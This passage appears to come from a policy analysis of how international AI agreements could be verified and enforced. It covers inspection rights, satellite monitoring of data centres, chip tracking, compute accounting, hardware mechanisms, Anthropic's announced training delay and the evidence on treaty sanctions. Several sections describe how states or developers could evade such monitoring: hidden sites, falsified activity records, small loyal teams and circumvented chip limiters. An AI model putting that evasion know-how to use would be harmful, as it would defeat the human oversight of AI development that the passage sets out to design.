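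The most useful rule to copy is the standing right of entry, which METR did not have at Anthropic. The right should cover any site that may hold enough chips for a restricted training run, including sites the government hasn't declared. Australia's experience suggests that a national government's signature won't be enough to get inspectors in. Private companies own most American data centres, so before its membership begins, each party should have to pass a law that lets inspectors into private sites.

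The protocol's compromise on notice is a sensible start. The government would learn the dates of a visit, and the inspectors would name the sites on the morning they arrive. Even that may be too much warning, because a company could stop a training run in minutes, whereas a prisoner's bruises from a beating may last a week. Inspectors could instead live near the most important sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

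Private interviews at an AI company would need more care than in a prison. If inspectors speak to one engineer and then ask for a particular server log, the company will know who told them about it. To protect sources, inspectors could interview forty people chosen partly at random, give each the same half hour, and wait before acting on anything they learn. No manager or company lawyer should attend.

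Protection from reprisals should apply whether the information given is "true or false", as it does under the protocol. An engineer may wrongly suspect a forbidden run, and few engineers will speak if they could lose their jobs over a mistake. Engineers should also be protected from prosecution for revealing company or state secrets to an inspector. Detainees in Rwanda were still afraid even though the country had accepted the protocol's ban on reprisals, so inspectors should contact their sources again some months later and report any dismissals or arrests.

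A permanent national inspectorate would make most of the visits. Its staff could hold security clearances and might get into military sites that no government would open to foreigners. But about a third of the protocol's parties had no such body in early 2018. Liberia has been required to set one up since the protocol took effect in 2006, and APT's *Base de datos OPCAT* still lists it as under consideration. An AI agreement should therefore require a state to have a working inspectorate before it receives any benefits of membership.

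Staffing AI inspections would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who hopes to work for the company under inspection also has a reason to be lenient, so the agreement might bar inspectors from taking such jobs for a year or two and pay them during that time.

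The international inspectorate's main task would be to check the national inspectorates, which might be protecting their own governments. Suppose a national inspectorate makes 200 visits a year and falsifies its reports on ten of them. If international inspectors repeat 20 of the visits, chosen at random, they have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one with a falsified report. If only one report is false, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore likely to expose habitual negligence, such as poor protection of model weights at many sites, but unlikely to find a single forbidden training run.

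Confidentiality could be narrower than under the protocol. The inspectors would keep technical findings private but publish an access record after every visit, showing which places they asked to enter, how long they waited and whether anyone refused an interview. A government would find it hard to argue that these details are trade secrets. The UN Subcommittee already announces when it suspends a visit, even though its reports are secret.

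Inspecting a data center differs from inspecting a prison because there is no prisoner to interview. A prisoner knows whether the guards beat him and usually wants someone to stop them. In a data center, the machines look and sound much the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster of chips can train medical models and cyberweapons.

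Inspectors could interview employees about the machines, but employees are worse witnesses than prisoners. An engineer may have worked on one small part of a model without knowing its total size, and those who do know may own shares that would lose value if the inspectors learned the truth. Interviews could still reveal a good deal about conduct duties, because the people who run safety tests know when a manager has told them to skip one. But an inspector with every right in the protocol could inspect the data centre, interview its staff in private and still not know whether the state had complied with a limit on training compute.

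## What an AI agreement must check beyond reports

Parties to an AI agreement may need evidence beyond reports and visits to find out what AI chips have been computing. This could include satellite images, records from the chips themselves or samples of a developer's training work. Human rights bodies have hardly any experience with such evidence. The nearest precedents come from arms control, and many of the methods exist only as designs.

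### The Soviet breach of the germ weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to be civilian. The whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons.

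In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments suspected the truth but had no right to enter the plant. They could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. From 1987 members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchanged yearly declarations about their biological research, and the Soviet declarations left out the weapons programme. Western governments began to understand its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

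The lack of verification also hurt states that complied. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 but had no good way to prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

Inspectors might not have stopped Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, since governments have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, even when they strongly suspected cheating. But Biopreparat shows that a great power can sign a ban, break it on an industrial scale and file false declarations for years.

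### How much a clean result proves

Simple arithmetic shows why the Soviet declarations were such weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 states are violating an agreement, and that compliant states always pass every check. Before anyone checks, each state has a 10% chance of being a violator.

All 900 compliant states file a clean report, and so do 95 of the 100 violators, because lying on a form is easy. The chance that a state with a clean report is a violator is:

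95 ÷ (95 + 900) = 9.5%

The report has barely changed the original 10%. Now suppose that inspectors visit all 1,000 states instead and miss 30% of violations. Thirty violators pass, along with the 900 compliant states:

30 ÷ (30 + 900) = 3.2%

An inspection's value depends on how hard it is for a violator to produce the same result as a compliant state. Even an inspection that misses almost a third of violations removes about two-thirds of the doubt about a state's compliance when it finds nothing.

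A second, equally good inspection would lower the figure to 1%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first's. For example, a second visit doesn't help if both teams overlook the same hidden building.

The assumption that compliant states always pass is optimistic, because records go missing and sensors break. If 10% of compliant states failed the inspection, a state that passed would still have only a 3.6% chance of being in violation. But 70 violators and 90 compliant states would fail, so a state that failed would more likely be compliant than not.

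If inspection is optional, the human rights record suggests that many violators will decline it. The probability that an accepting state is violating the agreement would then be well below 10% before inspection, so the other parties would learn less from inspecting it.

### Three duties and four kinds of evidence

How much evidence an agreement needs depends on what it requires. The table takes one duty of each kind.

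| Evidence | Publish a safety plan | Secure model weights | Stay below a training compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The plan itself | The developer's security rules and its own account of any breaches | A declared total |
| Remote observation | Whether the plan is online | Almost nothing | The size of large data centres, but not what their chips are doing |
| Technical records | Whether the promised tests took place | Who opened the files and how much data left the building | How many operations the chips did, and for which declared jobs |
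| On-site inspection | Whether staff know the plan and follow it | Whether the locks, access lists and defences work | How many chips are present and whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment |

For the safety plan, records and inspections become useful only if the agreement also requires the developer to follow its plan.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of how well a company protects its model weights, and the absence of a known theft proves little because a skilled thief may leave no trace. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) leave companies' general cybersecurity mostly outside their scheme, but they point out that employees could reveal whether the security rules that affect their daily work apply to most staff. Inspectors could also hire experts to try to break in.

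Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that both sides might monitor the data entering and leaving a data centre, which could give useful evidence about weights without anyone reading them. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the building's equipment lets out only 1 megabyte a second, copying them over the network would take at least 23 days. Inspectors could confirm this limit by examining the equipment. A thief could still carry out a disk, so guards would have to search people at the door.

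The other evidence could add most for the compute limit, which is also where researchers have done most of their work.

### Watching Horinger from above

The research group Epoch AI monitors Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from outside, mainly with satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment on a building gives a rough idea of how much power the chips inside can draw. Coloured streaks on the fans show that they are turning. Parked cars and water vapour above the cooling towers are also signs that a building is in use.

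Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, combines these signs with company disclosures and information about which chips Huawei had available. It estimates the site's power at 170 megawatts and its computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of measurement), up from 19,000 in mid-2025. Epoch AI could exclude one of the campus's three zones because its buildings lack the cooling that AI chips need.

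That is a lot to learn without the owner's help, but some of it is guesswork. For example, Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks hold equipment, a figure reported for the wider area. If every rack were full, the buildings would have the capacity of about 107,000 H100s.

The images also can't show what the chips are doing. An H100 performs roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour of training at typical efficiency. At that rate, Horinger could reach a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks without the images showing it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its chips without a measure such as a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

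Smaller data centres are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites research suggesting that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only three days to reach 10²⁴, one of the lower thresholds in current proposals. A lower limit may formally cover more dangerous models while being much harder to verify.

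Koopmanschap and Barten also note that Epoch AI had located the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch had looked only for large sites, so a government with spies and more analysts could certainly find more. Sales figures and other sources traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Of the rest, 1.1 million were attributed only to China in general, and 3.4 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

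Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements and conclude that finding hidden chips is the task that will fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. The proposals give more attention to supervising sites that inspectors already know about. The comparison covers only technical feasibility, so it leaves out the chance that a government would refuse to cooperate.

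### Following the chips

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe ten methods and group them by whose cooperation they need:

- Governments can use five on their own: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence.
- Three need permission from the state under suspicion: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
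- Two need the cooperation of chipmakers: chips that report where they are, and chips that send an alert when someone uses them in a forbidden way.

This grouping is useful because a violator will withhold whatever permission it can. The methods that need no permission are the hardest to block, but they reveal the least about what chips are computing. They work best in combination. A sudden rise in a region's power use could have many causes, but it would look more suspicious if customs records also showed a surge in imported AI chips. Wasil and colleagues also describe a way to evade each method, usually by hiding the site, falsifying the records or disguising the work.

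Precedents exist for most of the ten, though they aren't all encouraging. Nvidia once sold graphics chips that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Wasil and colleagues cite this as the closest precedent for chips that report forbidden training. But by 2022 the makers of mining software, who had far less money than a government, had found a way around the restriction.

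Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to a data centre. Governments would also have to declare the millions of chips already in use. Inspectors would count a random sample at each site and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips.

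Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips were used for, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The operator lists every job and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a country declares 500,000 chips, each as fast as an H100, and inspectors check six weeks of use. If they can account for 95% of the time, the remainder is enough for about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well below a limit of 10²⁶. If they can account for only 85%, the remainder is enough for 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the country could have broken the limit. Over a year, even the 5% gap would add up to about three times the limit.

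The operator's list could be false, so inspectors need ways to check it. They could pick random segments of a declared training run and repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results are about the same, the developer probably did the work it described. But a developer might invent results for work it never did, and researchers are still developing tests to expose this.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, which doesn't require inspectors to see what the chips are computing. Training a large model on many chips requires them to exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas answering a written question requires very little. Inspectors could therefore let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128 and limit communication between groups. Each group could still answer questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently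 train a large model together. A single group of 128 H100s would take more than sixty years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

The restriction could hamper the operator's service, because images and video need more data than text and might not get through. New training methods that need less communication could also make the restriction less effective. Even so, inspectors could enforce it with modified network equipment, cameras and visits, without seeing any code.

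### The six layers

Baker and colleagues begin with four questions that a verifier must answer about large uses of AI chips:

- Did the developer really do the work it declared?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any undeclared work?
- Does anyone have an undeclared data centre?

A violator needs only one way to escape detection. If the chance of being caught is 90% for undeclared work in a known data centre but 20% for work in a hidden one, the violator will build a hidden one. Better sensors in the known data centre would then not raise the chance of catching the violator. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by the type of violation it is least likely to detect.

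They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself.

The innermost layer relies on security features inside the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then keep a signed record of the chip's work. That record would give the most detailed evidence, but a government might not trust it if a rival had designed the chip. Older chips might also need replacing, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

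Two layers use equipment outside the chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with the declared work. Other sensors would measure power use, heat or electromagnetic signals to detect more activity than the declared work needed. Inspectors could add both to existing data centres, although the best taps would require new hardware beside the chips. Measurements from outside are also less precise, which matters when a 5% gap can hide a violation.

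The last three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. But a violator could use a small, carefully vetted team, and Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs.

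"Verifying International Agreements on AI" describes its six layers of verification as "largely independent", and how many violations they would miss depends heavily on whether that is true. If each layer missed 30% of violations and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss fewer than one violation in a thousand. But if one loyal team could defeat all three layers that depend on people, and one flaw in the equipment could defeat all three technical layers, the six would work like two and miss 9%. The real rate is probably somewhere between these figures, and nobody will know where until experts have tried to defeat a working system.

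Baker and colleagues treat satellites, financial audits and public information as supplements to the six, and think a determined state could evade these supplements. Satellites are useful partly because a government hiding a data centre from them needs unusual builders and suppliers, any of whom might talk.

### What inspectors could use today

The methods differ greatly in how ready they are.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
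|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usable now for large sites | Can't show what chips are computing |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | A small, loyal team may keep a secret |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Usable now if the state agrees | Misses undeclared sites |
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Usable now where companies cooperate | Each company sees only its own customers |
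| Restricted connections between groups of chips | Likely to need only modest engineering | Blocks some permitted work |
| Repeating samples of declared training | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | A developer may fake the records |
| External sensors and network taps | Need research and testing | Imprecise, or hard to install |
| Secure meters inside chips | Need research, new chips and years to spread | A rival may have built in a secret weakness |

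In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure methods inside chips were at least two years away. Progress since then has been slow. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods for feasibility in April and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. Meters that count a chip's operations still lacked working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread.

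Some methods that appear finished have passed only easy tests. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the operators in those tests weren't trying to disguise anything. Ansari also found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. Without that rate, nobody can set a sensible alarm threshold, so it would be premature to let alarms trigger inspections automatically.

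*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. The record would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used, but someone would still have to decide whether that use broke the rules.

In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares what a state tells it, what its own inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools and discusses three in detail.

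A public database of news, research papers and company announcements about AI ranked as the most feasible option, because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers ranked second. A complete, confidential list of the hardware in each data centre ranked lowest, because no international body has the power to demand one.

For a compute limit, this order is nearly the reverse of what the parties would want. Compute accounting depends on a hardware list, while a news database would rarely expose a secret training run. But the list's low rating applies to a world without a treaty. Governments that agreed to a compute limit could create the missing body in the same treaty, and the list would be fairly simple to compile.

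Nuclear verification methods can't show whether an AI system is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, and that no comparable measurement can reveal in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors could one day prove that a model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and still not know whether it was safe.

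### The price of letting inspectors in

The methods that work today mostly rely on giving inspectors access instead of on technology. If chips can't produce records that a rival would trust, inspectors have to visit more often and see more. Some states will refuse that access, including some that have nothing illegal to hide.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help its enemies. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is and how well it is defended. An agreement is possible only if some level of access would expose cheating without making the inspected state much less secure, and sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find support for this in Iraq's weapons programmes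 after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War.

The Biological Weapons Convention later ran into the same difficulty. Its members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and wouldn't catch cheats.

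AI could make this dilemma worse. Someone who checks a model may get a chance to steal it, whereas counting missiles doesn't teach anyone how to build one. But a compute limit may be easier to accept than a rule about how developers train their models, because a total number of operations reveals much less than the code. The locations of data centres are sensitive too, since an enemy could bomb them. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

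Engineers have several ideas for limiting what inspectors learn. One is Confidential Computing, a security feature that lets two parties combine secret data inside a chip and run only a program both have approved. A government could test a rival's model without seeing its weights or showing the rival the test questions. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the versions now on sale.

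Inspectors could also check a developer's records in a small data centre for which the two sides share responsibility. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers, so they could trust the results. The developer's side would control everything that left the building and might allow out only the word "pass" or "fail". This would need less new technology than redesigning millions of chips, but each side would have to make sure the other hadn't hidden a transmitter or a flaw.

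Such methods would also make a refusal stronger evidence of a violation. Suppose that, among the 1,000 states in the earlier example, 80 of the 100 violators refuse inspection. If half of the 900 compliant states also refuse because they fear for their secrets, only 15% of the states refusing are violators. If better protection of secrets reduces the compliant refusals to 5%, or 45 states, 64% of the states refusing are violators. It would then be harder for a violator to excuse its refusal by citing a reasonable worry about espionage.

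### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent promise by an AI company shows how far current evidence falls short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights.

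To check whether this was true, the Chinese government would first need a list of all the chips Anthropic could use, including those it rents from cloud companies, whose billing records could confirm the list. It would then need those chips' activity records for the whole period, including the weeks before the announcement, when no outsider knew there was anything to monitor. It would also need some way to check those records, such as rerunning samples of the declared work. Satellites wouldn't help, because Anthropic continued its other research and still had customers to serve, so its data centres would have looked busy either way.

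All this would show only that no pretraining took place. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage. If so, it would have fully kept its promise without changing anything. To show that the delay was effective, Anthropic would need evidence that it had planned to begin pretraining in November, such as a dated training schedule or a cancelled reservation for chips.

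Suppose Chinese officials begin with a 40% suspicion that the delay is fake. If a company faking a delay would make the same announcement 95% of the time, the announcement lowers their suspicion only to 39%. A clean result from an inspection that misses 30% of fakes would lower the original 40% to 17%. Lowering it to about 3% would take a check that misses only 5%. A suspicious rival therefore needs much better evidence than a friendly government does, but a company would be least willing to give that evidence to a rival.

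The announcement may be a little more credible than this suggests. Another LessWrong reader argued that an employee would probably expose such a public lie. That is plausible, but few employees may know the full training schedule, and Chinese officials might not trust an American company's staff to speak up.

Anthropic has begun to embed outside evaluators in the company, and they could confirm much of this without sending any records to Beijing. But Anthropic invited them, so a Chinese official would have little reason to believe them without some say in choosing them.

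The benefit of so much checking might be small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to study the announcement suggests the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research would continue in the meantime. It would not make sense for either government to expose or demand valuable secrets to verify a delay with so little effect.

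The same forecasters expect more from another of Amodei's commitments, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. They estimate that consistently waiting this long would postpone two later AI capability milestones by medians of about two and four weeks. The wait would be harder to verify than the pretraining delay. Access records could show that a researcher had used the new model on the third day, but someone would have to judge whether the work was meant to make models safer or more capable, and a lot of research does both.

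People in both the United States and China have noticed the gap. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after earlier slowdowns in the industry that it needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just improvised decisions. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic had said that a coordinated pause would need a credible way to show the leading laboratories had slowed down. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai described a proposed pause as a joint one by laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification.

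Developers could make future delays easier to believe with little effort. Before each large training run, a company could give a sealed copy of its schedule to a third party that both governments accept. If the company later announced a delay, the third party would open the copy and confirm the original date, without revealing anything about the model. A company could deposit a false schedule to get credit for a fake delay, so the practice would have to cover every large run, and the third party would publish how often the company missed its dates.

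## What happens after a violation is found

Evidence of a violation achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, describe how the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, ran into this problem. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, but American officials knew about or suspected some of them, and domestic politics kept the government from responding effectively. (Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit.) In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé gave an article on arms control the title *After Detection—What?*

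Many theories of international institutions assume that states mainly lack information. In the usual model, as Dai describes it, an institution tells states which of them are complying, and the others then retaliate against violators or trust them less. Human rights bodies often supply this information, but other states seldom retaliate.

### Treaties with and without sanctions

The broadest evidence on whether sanctions matter comes from a 2022 review by Poirier, Hoffman and their colleagues, which the two summarise for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. The team collected 224 statistical studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect.

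Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on human rights, security, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect on average. Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* found that enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results in those five fields. Enforcement meant a specific sanction from a court, committee or other authority, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Treaties with complaint procedures, oversight bodies or transparency rules did no better than those without.

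This result doesn't contradict Simmons and Creamer's findings about periodic reviews and torture. The meta-analysis compared treaties with and without an oversight body, not states with many reviews and states with few. A committee could improve the behavior of the states it reviews often and still show no average effect, because it reviews many others late or never.

The result for enforcement could also be a selection effect. If governments accept sanctions mainly for rules they already intend to follow, treaties with sanctions will have better results even if the sanctions deter no one.

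The review also doesn't show how large any benefit was in practical terms. The researchers converted each result into a Z-statistic so that they could compare outcomes as different as tariffs and torture. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose one study finds that a treaty cut child labour by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 0.4, and another finds a cut of 10 points, with a standard error of 5. The first scores 2.5 and the second only 2, although the second study's estimated effect is ten times larger. A pooled score near zero for human rights treaties means that the studies didn't detect a consistent effect, but it can't be converted into a practical quantity such as a number of prisoners.

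Some individual results are odd enough to call for caution. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), was associated with one of the largest reductions in child labour. This may be because trade raised family incomes, but it is also the sort of result that the paper about the WTO curing cancer warned about. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects of any treaty, including more child labour and no better health, but Reinbold found that early members vaccinated more children. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may join such treaties for diplomatic rewards, but Nielsen and Simmons found almost no sign of such rewards.

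The review also found that treaties did better when fewer countries negotiated them. This is plausible, because needing consensus among many governments tends to weaken the text. It is also mildly encouraging for AI, since a handful of countries could negotiate the most important rules.

### Trade benefits with human rights conditions

Some trade agreements include sanctions for human rights violations. *Trading Human Rights* (Hafner-Burton, 2005) calls a human rights clause "hard" if the other parties can withhold benefits over a violation, and "soft" if it only declares support for human rights. The main trade agreement for eastern and southern Africa had a soft clause, and its institutions took no formal notice when Zimbabwe's government terrorised its opponents.

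Hafner-Burton expects hard clauses to work better because they don't require anyone to change their mind. Persuading a government to stop torturing people takes years, and a coup or an election may replace the officials who were being persuaded. Under a hard clause, a government that still wants to torture may stop if it wants access to a foreign market more.

She tested this on 177 states between 1972 and 2002, using a five-level scale of repression based on Amnesty International's reports. She controlled for each state's democracy, income, trade, foreign investment and previous level of repression. States in at least one agreement with a hard clause were more likely to become less repressive the following year. For a state at the second-worst level, membership raised the chance of improvement by about six percentage points and lowered the chance of getting worse from 9% to 7%. Ratifying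 the Covenant or the Convention against Torture had no detectable effect.

The same results are much weaker evidence that the sanctions were responsible. In the main model, where a negative number means less repression, the estimates were −0.255 for hard clauses and −0.265 for soft clauses. Only the hard-clause estimate was statistically significant, because twice as many observations involved a hard clause, which made that estimate more precise. On two other measures of abuse, hard clauses looked somewhat better than soft ones, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

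Selection is a problem here too. In *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, Spilker and Böhmelt (2013) object that earlier work ignored how countries come to join these trade agreements. They matched members with similar non-members, using data up to 2009, and found that the agreements were unlikely to affect human rights. Hafner-Burton had checked whether repressive governments avoided agreements with hard clauses and found that they joined them about as often as other governments did. But that check can't distinguish repressive governments that were about to reform anyway from those that weren't.

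Her case studies are more persuasive because they show governments acting in response to a specific demand. After the 1994 genocide, the European Community set aside 22 million ECU, its unit of account, to help rebuild Rwanda, on condition that the new government respected human rights. Before the first payment, Rwandan soldiers massacred people while clearing a refugee camp. The Community withheld the money until the government agreed in 1995 to prosecute those responsible.

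When the Community considered banning some imports from Pakistan over forced child labour, Pakistan passed a law against child labour before the investigation had ended, though the law proved difficult to enforce. A list of imposed sanctions leaves out successful threats like this one, so it understates the influence of sanctions. Downs argues in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that enforcement in general is a strategy of deterrence, and that punishment is only one part of it.

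The failures of enforcement matter more for AI agreements. Zimbabwe gave up its benefits rather than reform. When China and Russia violated human rights, the governments that could have withheld benefits were unwilling to. France undercut the European sanctions on Rwanda by sending its own aid. Nearly all the states with hard clauses also had trade agreements with the European Union, whose market is far larger than most of theirs. The evidence is therefore mostly about weak states that wanted something from a rich trading partner.

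Politics also affected who received the benefits. The United States gave Côte d'Ivoire trade preferences in return for modest steps on child labour, although the Ivorian government was still committing serious political abuses. ECDPM's *Trade and Development Agreements for Human Rights?* points out that Mauritania received American preferences after it set up a body to address slavery, but that it had also recognised Israel and cut ties with Iraq. A country that violated an AI agreement could likewise be treated leniently if it was a useful ally.

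### Public criticism

Campaigners and small states usually have nothing to withhold from a violator, so they criticise it publicly, which is called naming and shaming. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, an early plan for the 2022 meta-analysis, listed naming and shaming alongside fines as a possible kind of enforcement. The published definition of enforcement required a specific sanction, so the favourable result for enforcement is not evidence that criticism alone works.

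Emilie Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) examined naming and shaming in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. After being singled out by critics, governments often improved political rights, for example by holding elections. But they rarely reduced killings and torture, which sometimes increased. A government that has to hold an election may use violence to frighten voters and win. Critics also tend to single out countries where abuse is already getting worse, which could produce the same pattern even if the criticism had no effect.

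Terman's finding that criticism from adversaries often backfires is a particular concern for AI, because the United States is the state most likely to accuse China of a violation, and vice versa. An accusation could also lead to more violations. If the US government announced that a Chinese laboratory had trained a model far above an agreed limit, American developers would have a strong argument for exceeding the limit too.

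Shaming may work better on companies, but only if they care more about their reputations than about their lead.

### Compliance with easy treaties

Some legal scholars think punishment is usually the wrong response. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, trace most violations to unclear wording, a state's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes it can't control. On this view, the appropriate remedies are to settle what the treaty means, offer money and expertise, and make every state's conduct more visible. They add that sanctions are costly and look illegitimate because major powers mostly impose them on weaker states.

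They also argue that the likelihood of discovery can deter a violator even without sanctions, because a violation is less rewarding once discovered. For example, a secret weapon is less useful once the enemy knows about it and has prepared a defence.

Their account would fit many breaches of an AI agreement. A developer might train a model in three stages, each below the compute limit, and sincerely believe that the stages count as separate runs. A small country's regulator might miss a deadline for reporting incidents because it employs only two engineers. Clarifying the rule for the developer or lending the regulator staff would be more useful than fining either.

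But the account doesn't fit every breach. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol limits air pollution in clear language that its members don't dispute, and it gave them enough time to comply. Members with greater political capacity did not comply better. Violations of the Washington Naval Treaty are also hard to blame on confusion, since one Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

Downs and colleagues have a more fundamental objection, that high compliance may only show that a treaty requires little. They imagine a school district that cuts rehearsals, and whose orchestras then switch to easier music. These orchestras make about as many mistakes as those in a district that kept its rehearsals, so a school board member who compares the two wrongly concludes that rehearsals are useless. States can likewise choose treaties that they can keep without much effort, which need hardly any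 enforcement.

One measure of how demanding a treaty is, called the depth of cooperation, is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A simple model shows how much punishment each depth requires. In the model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff and agree to reduce it. Either can gain for a while by secretly raising its tariff again, and the other responds by suspending the agreement for a number of periods. Each country values a benefit in the next period at 95% of the same benefit now.

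With these assumptions, two periods of suspension are enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Deeper cuts make cheating more profitable, so they require longer suspensions. Even the threat of ending the agreement forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. To deter a violation, the punishment must make the violator lose at least as much as it gains from the violation, regardless of how much the victim is harmed.

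The historical evidence is suggestive. The first nuclear arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union mostly froze the number of long-range missile launchers at existing levels. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. As trade rules became more demanding, sanctions became easier to impose. Under GATT, an accused country could block sanctions, and members authorised them only once. Under the WTO, they go ahead unless every member objects.

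The deep arms cuts around the end of the Cold War are hard to reconcile with the theory because they came without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the cuts may not have been much deeper than those Moscow would have made anyway. That is reasonable, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute, because its defenders can always reinterpret a deep agreement that succeeds without sanctions as a shallow one.

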